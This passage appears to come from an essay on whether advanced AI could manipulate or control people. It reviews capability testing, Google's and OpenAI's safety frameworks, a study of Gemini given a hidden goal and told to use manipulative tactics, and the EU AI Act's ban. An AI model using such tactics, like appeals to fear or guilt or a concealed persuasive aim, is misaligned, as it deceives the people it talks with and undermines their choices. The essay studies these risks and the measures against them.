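Testing more images of the same kind doesn't solve this. If 10,000 random images from one generator all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10,000 of that generator's images work. A superintelligence could use a different generator, just as an attacker can use gradients to find changes to a photograph that random noise almost never produces.

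Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time test of what a model can do as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities. Those users would have the same model, so the gap between today's models and a superintelligence could be far larger.

Some negative results would also hold for a superintelligence, because limits such as the sharpness of the eye apply to every attacker. Repeating the button test with each new generation of AI would be more informative than running it once. If the effect grew from half a point to one and then to two, we should worry about the next generation even if every system so far had failed to control anyone. An effect that stayed the same size over many generations would be mildly reassuring.

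### What companies test now

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules that September. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It uses test results and expert judgement to warn when a model may be close to the threshold. The threshold covers people misusing a model, and Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

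*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards arguing for one side. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

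In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. But the two versions changed opinions and got people to sign a petition about equally well, and both did better than the cards. Neither clearly increased donations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. Counting manipulative tactics in a transcript is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

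The results also varied by subject and country. The AI was most effective on investments, where it got more people to stake part of a bonus, and least effective on supplements. In the supplement experiments, the version that wasn't told to manipulate people did worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

These experiments measure biased choice. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments show how much a conversation adds to ordinary one-sided information. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, so nobody had to act against their own view, let alone do something they had promised to refuse. Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and left subliminal techniques for future work. They used small losses as a stand-in for real harm, which they say ethics prevented them from causing.

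OpenAI used to track persuasion as well, as one of four risk categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, with levels from low to critical. At the critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which is close to the test for a specified act. OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025).

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Gradual changes of opinion might well fail the last one. An image that reliably controlled people would be much more likely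 to count as new and immediate, so evidence from the button test could give OpenAI a reason to reconsider.

OpenAI now addresses persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and setting rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2026 revision made human agency one of five core values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully follow the rules. Such rules may reduce manipulation, but they don't measure how well a model could manipulate someone if it tried. The list of tracked capabilities may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a model neared its critical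 level for cyberattacks.

### What the EU bans

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

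The European Commission's guidelines use "subliminal" in the usual sense but extend it to touch as well as sight and sound, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. This definition fits a faintly altered photograph better than the heavily altered ones that have had the strongest effects on people. If viewers could plainly see a pattern but didn't realise it was influencing them, a court might have to decide whether it counted as manipulative instead.

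Regulators and scientists also need different evidence. To prove a breach of Article 5, a regulator has to show that a technique impaired people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. An image that made people press the left button and lose a few pence would be a major scientific discovery but probably not a breach. A chatbot that used well-known tricks to talk people into handing over their savings could break the law even if it revealed nothing new about the brain.
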